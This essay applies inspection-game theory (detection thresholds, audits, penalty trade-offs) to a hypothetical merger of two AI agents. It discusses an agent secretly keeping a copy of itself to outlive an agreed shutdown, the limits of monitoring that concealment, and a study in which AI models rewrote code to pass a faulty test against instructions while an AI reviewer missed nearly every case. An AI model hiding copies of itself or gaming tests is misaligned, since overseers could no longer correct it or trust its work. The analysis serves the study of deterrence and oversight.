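# Inspection games: deterring concealment when detection is uncertain

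## The problem: an agreement, a possible cheat and an inspector who cannot look everywhere

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party has promised to keep a rule, could gain by secretly breaking it, and faces an inspector who cannot check everything. Suppose a state stores 100 sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel and has promised by treaty not to remove the fuel, which contains plutonium that could be extracted for weapons. An inspector has the time and equipment to check ten casks. If the state has emptied one cask and the inspector picks ten at random, the chance of finding the empty one is 10 percent. If the inspector checks the ten nearest the door every year, the chance is zero, because the state will empty a cask farther back.

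Whether a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the state depends on what it would gain from the plutonium and what it would lose if the inspector found the fuel missing. A state with a lot to lose may well leave the fuel alone, but another might take it.

### The parts of the game

The party that checks is the *inspector*, and the party being checked is the *inspectee*. A *payoff* is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for one of them. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets both payoffs to zero when the inspectee complies, so all other payoffs are measured relative to compliance. The inspectee gains d from an undetected violation and suffers a penalty b from a detected one. Suppose that the plutonium in one cask is worth d = 10 to the state and that the penalty for being caught is b = 50, in the same unit.

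In this model, the inspector loses whenever a violation happens, but loses less if it is detected. The best result for the inspector is a year with no violation.

An *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the inspector examines ten casks, the state's expected payoff from emptying one is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Complying gives it zero, so it does better by cheating. If the inspector examines twenty, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and the state does better by complying. The deterrence threshold is the detection probability above which violating has a negative expected payoff, and it is reached somewhere between ten and twenty casks. In the literature, β is the probability that the inspector misses a violation, so the detection probability is 1 − β.

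A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as drawing the ten casks by lot instead of always taking the ten by the door. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by deviating alone. Avenhaus illustrates both ideas with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In this version, with invented figures, the fare is €3, the fine for riding without a ticket is €60, and checking one passenger costs the company €6. If the company checks everybody, everybody pays, and the checks are wasted money. If it therefore checks nobody, nobody pays, and checking becomes worthwhile again, so no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

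Random choices can be stable. Suppose the company checks one passenger in twenty and one passenger in ten rides free. A free rider then pays an average of €60 × 1/20 = €3 in fines, which equals the fare, so passengers gain nothing by switching between paying and riding free. Each check costs €6 and brings in an average of €60 × 1/10 = €6 in fines, so the company gains nothing by checking more or less.

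According to Avenhaus, Munich's actual fares, fines and frequency of checks came close to the first of these conditions, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that one reason was habitual free riders, who had learned to spot the inspectors before being checked. A random inspection has its calculated chance of catching a violator only if the inspectee cannot anticipate it.

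Inspection games resemble quality control and search games but need different mathematics. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes them from both. Quality control has no adversary. A factory that tests a sample of its light bulbs faces chance defects, and nobody has hidden the bad bulbs in the cartons that the tester tends to skip. Search games have an adversary, but one who is not breaking a rule. A submarine that evades a destroyer in wartime is doing what it is supposed to do, and the destroyer's captain wants to find it but cannot hope to persuade its crew to stop evading. An inspection, by contrast, is meant to persuade the inspectee not to cheat.

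If we assume the inspectee will cheat and ask only how to catch it soonest, the best inspection plan depends on technical quantities such as the detection probability of each visit. A model of whether the inspectee will cheat at all also needs payoffs, which are political judgements. No instrument can measure the 10 and the 50 in the cask example. Relying on such judgements is awkward for nuclear safeguards, and more so in the second case below, where the inspectee is an AI agent.

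Arms-control officials have also complained that game theorists always treat a state as a possible cheat, even after it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus replies that the assumption is not an accusation. To show that compliance is an equilibrium, one has to work out what a state would get by deviating and find that it would get less.

### From test bans to safeguards

The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s, during negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests. A small underground explosion can resemble an earthquake on a seismograph, and the Soviet Union was willing to accept only a handful of visits a year, so an inspector would have to choose which tremors to investigate. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed how to use a fixed quota of visits over time, and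 in 1966 Michael Maschler showed what an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy in advance.

These early studies dealt at length with strategy but said little about measurement error, according to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) in *Inspection games in arms control*. That changed with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Its inspectors rely on material accountancy, which compares the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records with the amount they can measure there. The two figures never agree exactly. A shortfall may mean theft or merely an imprecise instrument, so the inspector needs a statistical test. Any such test will sometimes indicate a theft that did not happen (a false alarm, with probability α) and sometimes miss a real one. From 1985 the research extended to treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and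 chemical weapons, and to Iraq and North Korea, where the NPT system was widely thought to have failed. By 1995, *Inspection Games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, described a special area of game theory with applications well outside arms control. Tax audits, customs and environmental rules all pose the same kind of problem.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the NPT, stated in 1972 that its safeguards were meant to deter states from diverting nuclear material "by the risk of early detection", a phrase quoted by Avenhaus and Krieger. The stated aim is to make cheating risky, without guaranteeing that it will be detected.

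### Two agents that want to merge

Some writers on advanced AI have described a hypothetical agreement that raises the same problem. Imagine two AI agents, A and B, which have different aims and each control resources such as computers, money and factories. A fight would destroy part of what both of them have. Trade is better, but it has drawbacks too. In July 2008 the programmer Wei Dai suggested a third option, merging, in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a post to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. Dai points out that two companies that wish to cooperate can also trade or merge. Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side knows things that the other does not. Merging avoids some of that, but the owners of a merged company must keep paying to keep its managers in line for as long as the company lasts.

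Dai thought that AIs might avoid that last burden. The two agents could build a third agent designed to pursue their combined aims, and hand everything over to it. They would need to check the new agent only once, while building it. Dai guessed that this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He also guessed that a whole society of AIs might merge into one this way.

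The new agent is the *successor agent*. Its goals, in Dai's proposal, are a weighted average of the goals of A and B. If U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome serves each of them, the successor chooses whatever makes

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

as large as possible, where w is A's share, a number between 0 and 1. The share measures influence, which is a different thing from a percentage of the resources. Suppose that each agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of the resources devoted to its aim, so that the first factory matters more to it than the hundredth. With w = 0.5 the successor splits everything evenly. With w = 0.6 it gives A's aim about 69 percent. The agents would settle w by bargaining, and an agent that could do a lot of damage in a fight would presumably get a bigger share.

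Dai soon found cases in which this recipe fails. In an example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants at least 60 percent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60 percent turned into staples, and neither cares about anything short of its target. A successor that adds up the two goals will pursue whichever target has even slightly better odds and drop the other. The AI whose target has worse odds can foresee this and will refuse to merge. One repair, raised in later discussion, is a lottery in which the agents bargain over probabilities and a single random draw then fixes the weights.

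A weighted sum can also be a poor design for a successor when the two agents have different beliefs. Dai imagines two AIs in front of a locked safe, each 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but with different combinations in mind. A try costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2 units, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI on its own would try, for an expected 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, expect 1.35 from a try, and leave the safe shut, so both agents would rather stay separate. The weighted sum is therefore only one of the designs that two agents could agree on, but it is a convenient model because a single number, w, records how much each of them got out of the deal.

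The physical mechanism for the merger owes a good deal to Tim Freeman, another contributor to SL4, who considered how one AI could prove to another what code it runs. The first AI could let the second watch while the two build a replacement from scratch, running the agreed code, and then hand its resources to the replacement and shut down. According to the dates in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai had raised the question of proving one's source code on the list two days before *trade or merge?*. Dai returned to the subject on 31 July 2009 in "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation", a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The post adapted Freeman's method to a merger by having the second AI, B, shut down as well, so that the one replacement inherits from both. Dai called the technique "secure joint construction" and, in the arguments that followed, also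 sketched a formal model of it.

A later commenter on LessWrong broke the merger into four steps and made the handover gradual:

1. A and B bargain over the design of the successor, including the share w.
2. They build it in a place that both of them can watch.
3. They transfer their resources to it bit by bit.
4. Both of them shut down, and the successor pursues the combined goals.

The gradual transfer is there for safety. If B stops handing over its factories halfway, A can stop too, and has lost little.

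Current AI systems do not merge in this sense. Engineers sometimes average the parameters of two neural networks and call the result a merged model, but the networks have not bargained over anything and have no property to hand over. People disagree about whether future systems will be able to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* considers it likely that AIs will cooperate far more easily than people do, with merging as the main example, and infers that they would then not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Critics reply that the ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually, and that there is no reason to expect perfect mergers to arrive all at once. Either way, the merger is a useful thought experiment here because it takes the inspection problem to an extreme.

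### Why watching the shutdown is not enough

Step 4 is the weak one, because a program is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Running the model takes far more hardware than storing it, but a stored copy can be run later. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge recalls the writer Scott Alexander's worry that AIs "can replicate incredibly quickly" and so crowd one another out. In a merger, one extra copy is enough to cause trouble. If A has hidden a copy of itself, B can watch A shut down, with every machine in the room switched off, and learn only that this instance of A has stopped.

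A copied file is much harder to detect than plutonium stolen from a cask. Material accountancy works because matter is conserved, so a theft leaves a shortfall that an inspector can find by measuring carefully and checking the records. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, with no shortfall to measure, so B has to look for the copy itself, which could be in any of a great many places.

Dai's argument for merging does not address this difficulty. Under that argument, A and B need to check the successor only once, during construction. That may well be right, since they can inspect every part of the successor, but B cannot learn what A left behind by inspecting it.

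A would also have a motive. The successor already gives A's aims a weight of w, but a hidden copy would give them a weight of 1, and its efforts would add to the successor's. If A has kept back some money or computers as well, the copy could use them from the start. If not, it might still earn or steal some, or persuade others to provide them.

The merger also has no obvious referee, whereas in nuclear safeguards the IAEA stands between the states. Dai noted in 2008 that minds unable to merge but able to rewrite their own goals could combine with the help of a trusted third party, but only until two groups remained, because no third party would then be left. So B has to be the inspector until the shutdown, and the successor has to take over afterwards. A is the inspectee throughout, even after it has officially ceased to exist.

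In the LessWrong discussion of the four steps, one participant objected that the simultaneous shutdown is open to defection, and added from experience in business that almost every deal includes some cheating, in a new form every time. The reply was that an AI could devise a very secure merging process, and that people need not work out the details for it. That is a fair answer for the construction site but a much less convincing one for the copy, which A could have made and sent away long before the bargaining began, when B had no reason to be watching. B is then in roughly the same position as the inspector of the casks, with some chance of finding a violation but no way of ruling one out, and the safety of the merger depends on how much that chance deters A.

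## How likely must detection be to deter?

The deterrence threshold follows from the three payoffs in Avenhaus's model, which are 0 for complying, d for an undetected violation and −b for a detected one. Write p for the detection probability, 1 − β. A violator gains d with probability 1 − p and loses b with probability p, so the expected payoff from violating is

(1 − p) × d − p × b.

Complying is better when this number is below zero, which means that (1 − p) × d is smaller than p × b. Adding p × d to both sides turns the condition into d < p × (b + d), and dividing by b + d gives the deterrence threshold:

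p > d / (b + d).

The sum b + d is the difference between a violator's payoff when the violation goes undetected and when it is detected, and the threshold is the gain divided by that sum. In the cask example the gain was 10 and the penalty 50, so the threshold is 10/60, or about 16.7 percent. Deterring the state therefore requires checking at least seventeen casks out of a hundred.

The penalty, b, is how much worse off a violator who is caught ends up than someone who complied. A free rider on the Munich trains saves the €3 fare if not caught. If caught, the rider pays €60 instead of €3 and is €57 worse off than an honest passenger. The threshold is therefore 3/(57 + 3), or 5 percent, which matches the one check in twenty that made passengers indifferent. If a firm earns €8 million by dumping waste illegally and is fined €5 million when the regulator finds out, it is still €3 million ahead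 of an honest competitor. Its b is negative, so even certain detection would not deter it.

Dividing the top and bottom of the threshold by d gives 1/(1 + b/d), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of penalty to gain. If the gain and the penalty both double, the threshold does not change.

| Penalty compared with gain | b/d | Detection probability needed | Needed if the penalty is really half as large |
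|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth of the gain | 1/9 | 90% | 95% |
| Equal to the gain | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Nine times the gain | 9 | 10% | 18% |
| Ninety-nine times the gain | 99 | 1% | 2% |

The last column is there because nobody can measure b/d precisely. An inspector who relies on a heavy penalty is the most exposed to a wrong guess, since halving a large ratio nearly doubles the threshold. The inspector can allow for this by planning for the least favourable plausible ratio. If the penalty is thought to be between three and nine times the gain, the thresholds are 25 and 10 percent, and the inspector should aim above 25 percent. Even then, the inspectee acts on its own estimates of the penalty, the gain and the chance of detection. A state that believes inspectors will miss almost everything may cheat even if they would in fact detect it half the time.

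An inspector can also look in the right place and miss the violation. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, therefore multiply the share of people checked by the chance that a check exposes a violator. The product has to exceed the threshold, which is 20 percent when the penalty is four times the gain. If a check exposes half of violators, the inspector has to check more than 40 percent of people. If it exposes only 15 percent, even checking everyone is not enough, and the inspector needs a better instrument or a heavier penalty.

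### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Inspections cost money and threatening a larger penalty costs little, so the table seems to favour checking one cask in a hundred and making the penalty enormous. The economist Becker (1974) worked out when this is a good idea in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He adds up the costs of crime to society, which are the harm from offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments, and looks for the policy that minimizes the total.

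If offenders care only about the average outcome, deterrence depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. (Becker's offender keeps the proceeds and is then punished, so the punishment corresponds to b + d, and the condition for deterrence is the same as above.) The government can then halve the probability and double the punishment without changing the number of crimes, and it saves money on police and courts. The same reasoning applies to each further halving, so the best policy is a probability close to zero and a punishment large enough to make up for it. Becker saw something like this in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which caught few criminals and punished them severely.

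There are several reasons not to push punishment to the limit, some of them Becker's own. One is that an offender can lose only so much. If a thief who owns €1,000 takes €500, the threshold is still 500/1,500, or a third, even with the largest possible fine. A court can go beyond the thief's wealth by using prison. But a fine only moves money from one person to another, while a prison sentence hurts the prisoner and also needs guards and buildings, so making punishment heavier no longer obviously saves resources. Becker put American spending on probation, parole and institutions in the 1960s at about $1 billion a year. The limit on losses is also a problem with merging agents, because an agent that has already shut down has little left to lose.

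Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, as Becker notes. He points out that England seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser offences even while the law provided for it. Making a punishment ten times as heavy does not raise the expected punishment if juries convict a tenth as often. They are often reluctant because they worry about mistakes, and in a later lecture Becker added that the state should take into account the likelihood of punishing innocent people. A wrongful execution is much worse than a wrongful €50 fine, so a policy of rare, severe punishments needs far better evidence than a policy of frequent, small ones, and better evidence costs money.

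Deterrence also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Suppose an offender has 100, including the proceeds of the crime. One policy carries a 50 percent chance of losing 20 and another a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the average loss is 10 under both. If the offender's satisfaction grows with the square root of money, average satisfaction is about 9.5 under the first policy and 9.0 under the second, so the rare, heavy penalty deters more. If the offender likes gambling and satisfaction grows with the square of money, the averages are 8,200 and 9,000, so the frequent, mild penalty deters more.

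People with experience of the courts generally believe that a change in the likelihood of punishment affects crime more than a change in its severity. On Becker's account, this implies that criminals, on balance, like risk. It could equally mean that they do not think very far ahead, which is separate from their attitude to risk. Becker's argument for rare and heavy penalties is strongest for cautious offenders, since for them such penalties increase deterrence as well as reducing police costs.

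The last difficulty is usually called marginal deterrence, and the standard reference is Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). If the penalty for robbery is death, a robber loses nothing more by killing the witness. When every violation carries the same penalty, someone who has decided to break the rule has no reason to break it only a little. In the merger, suppose that the successor would destroy any hidden copy and give A's aims no further weight, whether the copy is a single file or commands ten factories. If A is going to keep a copy anyway, it might as well keep the factories. The usual response is to make penalties heavier for worse violations, and the inspector can also look hardest for the violations that would do the most damage. But lighter penalties for small violations raise the detection probability needed to deter them.

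Becker's aim also differs from a merging agent's. He asks how many offences society should permit, and the answer is usually more than zero, because catching the last shoplifter would cost more than the shoplifting. B has to be stricter with A, because one well-equipped copy may be enough to undo the merger.

### What audits do

The probability of detection is hard to vary on purpose, and governments seldom allow it. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied it across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800 each. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. The other 325 villages kept the usual odds.

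To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and Olken compared the resulting estimate of the road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always blows off the truck or sinks into the ground, so the team built four short test roads, where nobody stole anything, to measure this loss.

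In villages with the usual odds of an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the drop range from about five percentage points (too few to rule out chance) to about nine, depending on the statistical method, and Olken's preferred estimate is eight. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop, since villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for them.

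An audit rate of 4 percent deters theft only if the penalty is more than 24 times the gain, so it is not surprising that officials facing that rate stole. The formula cannot easily explain why about a fifth of the money still disappeared in the group that was certain to be audited, where any penalty should have been enough.

Olken's explanation is that audits rarely led to punishment. The auditors reported some problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a purchase without proper bids. The auditors rarely had proof of theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted in any case. Officials mainly had to fear that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. This mattered most to village heads who faced re-election within two years, and in their audited villages only about 6 percent of the money was estimated to be missing.

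The p in the formula has to be the probability that a violation leads to the penalty, which is the product of several probabilities. If the auditors visit every village but only one thief in ten is punished, p is 10 percent, and deterrence requires a penalty more than nine times the gain. Likewise, in a merger, searching every data centre on Earth for A's copy is of little use to B if the search finds only ambiguous traces or if nobody acts on the findings.

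Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check, so favouritism may have offset part of the benefit. In the villages with a 4 percent chance of audit, officials still spent most of the money on the road. They faced other controls, including a rule that villagers had to approve the accounts before the next instalment arrived, and some may have been honest. The formula also treats violation as a yes-or-no choice, whereas an official can steal only the part that is easiest to hide.

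*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment, in which the Danish tax authority followed more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, announcing a high chance of an audit. The letters led people to declare more income, but only of the kind they report themselves, on which evasion was substantial. Evasion was close to zero, with or without a letter, on wages and other income that an employer or a bank reports directly to the authority.

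NBER's 2010 summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall rate of evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. A Danish employee is unlikely to be audited in any given year, but one who understates their salary is almost certain to be caught, because the tax authority already has the employer's figure to compare with the return. The audit rate alone would therefore greatly underestimate the detection probability p.

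This is encouraging for inspectors in general, since records held by third parties can raise p with little effort. B might get the same help from companies that sell computing power and know who bought it, but a copy stored on a disk and not running leaves no such record.

Most audits are worth doing only because they deter evasion by people who are never audited. Giaccobasso and Perez-Truglia point out that, except with large taxpayers, the money auditors recover does not justify the cost of the audits. Ticket inspectors, whose cost the Munich treasurer complained about, can likewise be worth employing if they frighten enough other passengers into paying.

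Environmental regulation has the opposite puzzle. The economist Winston Harrington observed in 1988 that American regulators rarely inspected polluting plants and seldom fined the violators they found, yet the plants seemed to comply most of the time. By the threshold formula, they should have cheated. Economists call this the Harrington paradox. Harrington's solution was that a regulator can keep two lists. A plant that breaks the rules moves to a list with frequent inspections and stiff fines, and stays there until it has complied for some time. The fine for a first violation may then be tiny, because the full penalty, b, also includes years of close scrutiny.

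Other economists have questioned whether there is much of a paradox. In 2006, Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle found in Norwegian records that minor violations, which cost a firm little, were widespread, while serious ones, for which the regulator could credibly threaten harsh punishment, were rare. This is roughly what the formula predicts. Both explanations suggest that the visible fine is a poor measure of b, just as the audit rate is a poor measure of p.

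### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a rise in either p or b can make up for a fall in the other. Criminologists have studied for decades whether this holds in practice, and they have usually concluded that p matters more. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews the evidence and concludes, more precisely, that the certainty of apprehension deters and that the severity of the punishment matters much less.

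The evidence on severity comes from a few changes in the law that resemble experiments. Under California's "three strikes" rule, people with two convictions for certain serious felonies faced 25 years or more for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared them with people who had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser offense. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group with two strikes, a moderate effect for a very large increase in punishment. Richmond, Virginia, sent felons who committed gun crimes to the federal courts, which gave much longer sentences, but Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no effect on gun homicides. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found almost no drop in offending at that age.

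Randi Hjalmarsson studied how young American men estimated their own chance of going to jail for stealing a car. When they reached the age at which they would be tried in adult courts, their estimates rose by about five percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. This matters for the formula because one could otherwise suspect that the young men in Florida had not noticed the change in the law.

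Increasing a very light penalty can do more. In an experiment by David Weisburd and others on people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, which the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin infers that penalties have diminishing returns, since a few days in jail are much worse than none, but adding five years to a twenty-year sentence has little effect on what people do. His earlier review for economists, *Deterrence* (Nagin 2013), likewise found at most a modest effect from lengthening sentences that were already long.

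The evidence on how the certainty of detection affects crime comes mostly from studies of policing. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud rose much less. Washington raised its terrorism alert level four times between 2002 and 2003. Each time, the number of police around the National Mall rose by perhaps half, and crime there fell. When Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd doubled police patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots in Minneapolis, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent.

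Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present where it would otherwise happen, and much less by solving it afterwards. If so, these studies do not quite measure the formula's p. A burglar who sees a policeman outside a house may give up because he would get nothing, as well as because he might be caught. Nagin also stresses that the evidence is about the chance of arrest, with little on the later steps of prosecution and sentencing.

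### What carries over to a calculating agent

A merging agent of the kind Dai had in mind would resemble the formula's inspectee more than most human criminals do. It would have a definite goal, compare its options and act on the comparison. Several reasons why severe penalties have little effect on people might then not apply. A man of twenty may hardly care about his fifties, so the last decade of a long sentence does little to deter him, but an agent that plans over centuries could give every year its full weight. Nagin suggests that arrest matters so much to people partly because family and friends disapprove and jobs disappear, however light the sentence. An agent without friends or a career would have only the official penalty to consider. For such an agent, b might substitute for p about as well as Becker's arithmetic implies, and the evidence that long sentences deter people only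 weakly would be a poor guide to its behavior.

The agent's attitude to risk would depend on its goal. An agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources is cautious, so a rare, heavy penalty would deter it more than the formula predicts. Dai's paperclip AI cares about nothing short of its target. If it agreed to settle the merger by lottery and lost the draw, complying would leave it with nothing, so no penalty could make it worse off. Its b is therefore zero, and only certain detection would deter it.

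The lessons about p carry over more safely, since they concern the inspector as much as the inspectee. Auditors who cannot prove theft will deter a clever agent no better than they deter a village head. The benefit of visible patrols probably does not carry over, because copying a file is more like fraud than robbery, and the disappearance of the Danish police affected fraud much less than robbery.

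Today's AI agents are not calculating agents in this sense, and the existing experiments concern a much milder offence than hiding a copy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI models programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code to fit the test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. When working alone, 7 percent cheated, but 94 percent did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

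Vaid then had a second AI inspect each submission and accept or reject it. The inspector approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw these cheats, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway.

The formula may explain this. Vaid describes no penalty for the agent beyond the rejection itself. If rejection only takes away the gain, b is zero and the threshold is d/d, or 100 percent. An inspector who catches 171 cheats out of 172 falls just short of that, and even perfect detection would only make the agent indifferent. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised, and copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Because the line mentions both the reversal and the penalty, the drop cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

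This reading is tentative, because the experiments don't establish that the agents were weighing gains against losses. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as a sort of permission, and that any cheat in the record, accepted or not, also shows agents a method. Honest code kept failing the faulty test, while the recorded cheat passed it.

The threshold can still apply when people imitate others instead of calculating. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population of people who switch to whatever seems to be working for others. Cheating spreads when its average payoff is higher than that of complying and shrinks when it is lower, so the threshold is the same as before. But the imitators have to see the penalties as well as the cheating, and in Vaid's main experiment with the reviewer there were no penalties to see.

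The models differed greatly. The figures above are for one OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. An agent that does not want what cheating would bring has a d of zero or less and needs no deterring. B would gladly merge with such an agent, but A's good behaviour on small matters is weak evidence of what it would do when cheating could gain it a working copy of itself. B therefore has to set p as if A were tempted.

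## When both sides randomize: why harsher penalties may not reduce cheating

So far, the inspector has set the detection probability and the inspectee has reacted to it, but inspectors react too. A transport company whose inspectors find no free riders for a month will probably cut back on checks, and passengers may notice. When both sides adjust to each other, a heavier penalty can lead to fewer inspections and just as much cheating.

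The simplest model has one inspector and one inspectee, who each choose without seeing what the other does. The inspectee either complies or violates. The inspector either inspects, at a cost of k, or does nothing. An inspection always exposes a violation, and catching one is worth r to the inspector, where r is larger than k. The table gives the inspectee's payoff first and the inspector's second.

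| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee complies | 0, −k | 0, 0 |
| Inspectee violates | −b, r − k | d, 0 |

A violation may also harm the inspector. Any part of that harm that catching the violation would undo belongs in r. The rest does not affect the decision to inspect, so the table leaves it out.

As with the Munich ticket checks, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always want to switch. Any equilibrium must therefore be in mixed strategies.

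### Solving the game

Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects and q the probability that the inspectee violates. The inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying when p equals the deterrence threshold, d/(b + d). At any other value of p, the inspectee would always make the same choice, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

An inspector who inspects pays k every time and gains r with probability q, so the expected payoff is q × r − k. Doing nothing gives zero. The two are equal when

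q = k/r.

Each side's probability therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. The penalty, b, affects how often the inspector inspects but does not appear in the formula for the probability of a violation.

Suppose d = 1, k = 1 and r = 5. The last column below is the violation rate multiplied by the chance of no inspection.

| Penalty (b) | Inspections | Violations | Violations that go undetected |
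|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 18% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 saves four inspections out of five, but it prevents no violations, and more of them go undetected.

When the penalty rises to 9, the inspector is still inspecting half the time, so a violator can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, and violations stop at first. Each visit still costs the inspector 1 but now finds nothing, so the inspector cuts back. Once the inspection rate falls below 10 percent, violators can again expect to gain, and violations increase until one inspectee in five is cheating. At that point the expected benefit of an inspection, 0.2 × 5 = 1, equals its cost, so the inspector has no reason to cut back further.

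Cheaper inspections or more valuable catches do reduce violations. If k falls from 1 to 0.5, the violation rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. Better instruments also help. According to the formula that Kolokoltsov and colleagues give for imperfect checks, the rate rises from 20 to 40 percent if inspections expose only half of violations.

The result also assumes that the inspector can inspect as often as it likes. Suppose it can inspect at most 30 percent of the time. With a penalty of 1, deterrence would require inspecting 50 percent of the time, so everyone violates. With a penalty of 9, the inspector can meet the threshold, and violations fall from 100 to 20 percent. A heavier penalty may therefore greatly help an inspector that is short of staff, like the one with time for only ten casks.

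### Treating the police like the weather

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he points out that someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out needs only the probability of rain, because the weather does not respond to the decision. But a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis calls treating the second problem like the first the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who had no opponent, and finds it in writing on regulation, economic sanctions and organizations.

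This directly challenges Becker, who lets the government choose the probability of conviction. If the police weigh their own costs, a heavier punishment changes how often they enforce the law but leaves the crime rate unchanged. Becker and Tsebelis disagree mainly about whether a government can make its police keep looking for crime when there is little to find. Becker's argument requires that it can, while Tsebelis's equilibrium assumes that it can't.

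The game could explain why longer sentences often seem to have little effect on crime, since the police may respond to them by easing off. But it cannot explain why the harsher penalties for 18-year-olds in Florida had so little effect, because the police there rarely know a burglar's age before the arrest and so cannot have eased off just for that age group.

### Replies to the paradox

Critics soon objected that the model was too simple. In *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argues that the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook argues that it needs more than two players.

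The inspector can avoid this result by committing to inspect slightly more often than the threshold requires. If inspectees believe the commitment, they all comply. A heavier penalty then lowers the inspection rate the inspector must commit to, much as Becker would expect.

An inspector can also earn that belief over time. The economist Luciano Andreozzi studied long-run inspectors in 2010. Suppose an inspector deals with hundreds of firms, one after another, and each firm hears how the inspector treated the ones before it. Skipping a visit saves k today but may encourage later firms to cheat. An inspector who cares enough about the future will keep inspecting even when it finds nothing, and the penalty again determines how much inspection is enough. Agent B cannot rely on this in a merger, because it deals with one partner once and then shuts down. The successor will last longer, but it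 may have only A's copy to look for.

When inspectors commit to an inspection rate in advance, rewarding them for catching violators can increase violations, as the title of Andreozzi's 2004 paper, *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, suggests. In the example above with a penalty of 1, an inspector who commits to inspecting just over half the time gets full compliance and spends about 0.5 per inspectee. If it commits to just under half, everyone violates, it catches about half of them, and it earns about 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 per inspectee. It therefore does better when everyone violates, unless it loses more than 2.5 from each violation in some other way. A larger reward strengthens this incentive, whereas in the simultaneous game a larger reward reduces violations.

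Others question the equilibrium itself. An inspectee who follows the mixed strategy earns zero on average, the same as complying earns for certain. A cautious inspectee might therefore comply, because complying has the best worst case, which makes it the *maximin* strategy. Any penalty above zero is then enough to prevent cheating. But the inspector's safest option is to do nothing, and an inspectee who expects that would gain by cheating, so it is not an equilibrium for both to play safe.

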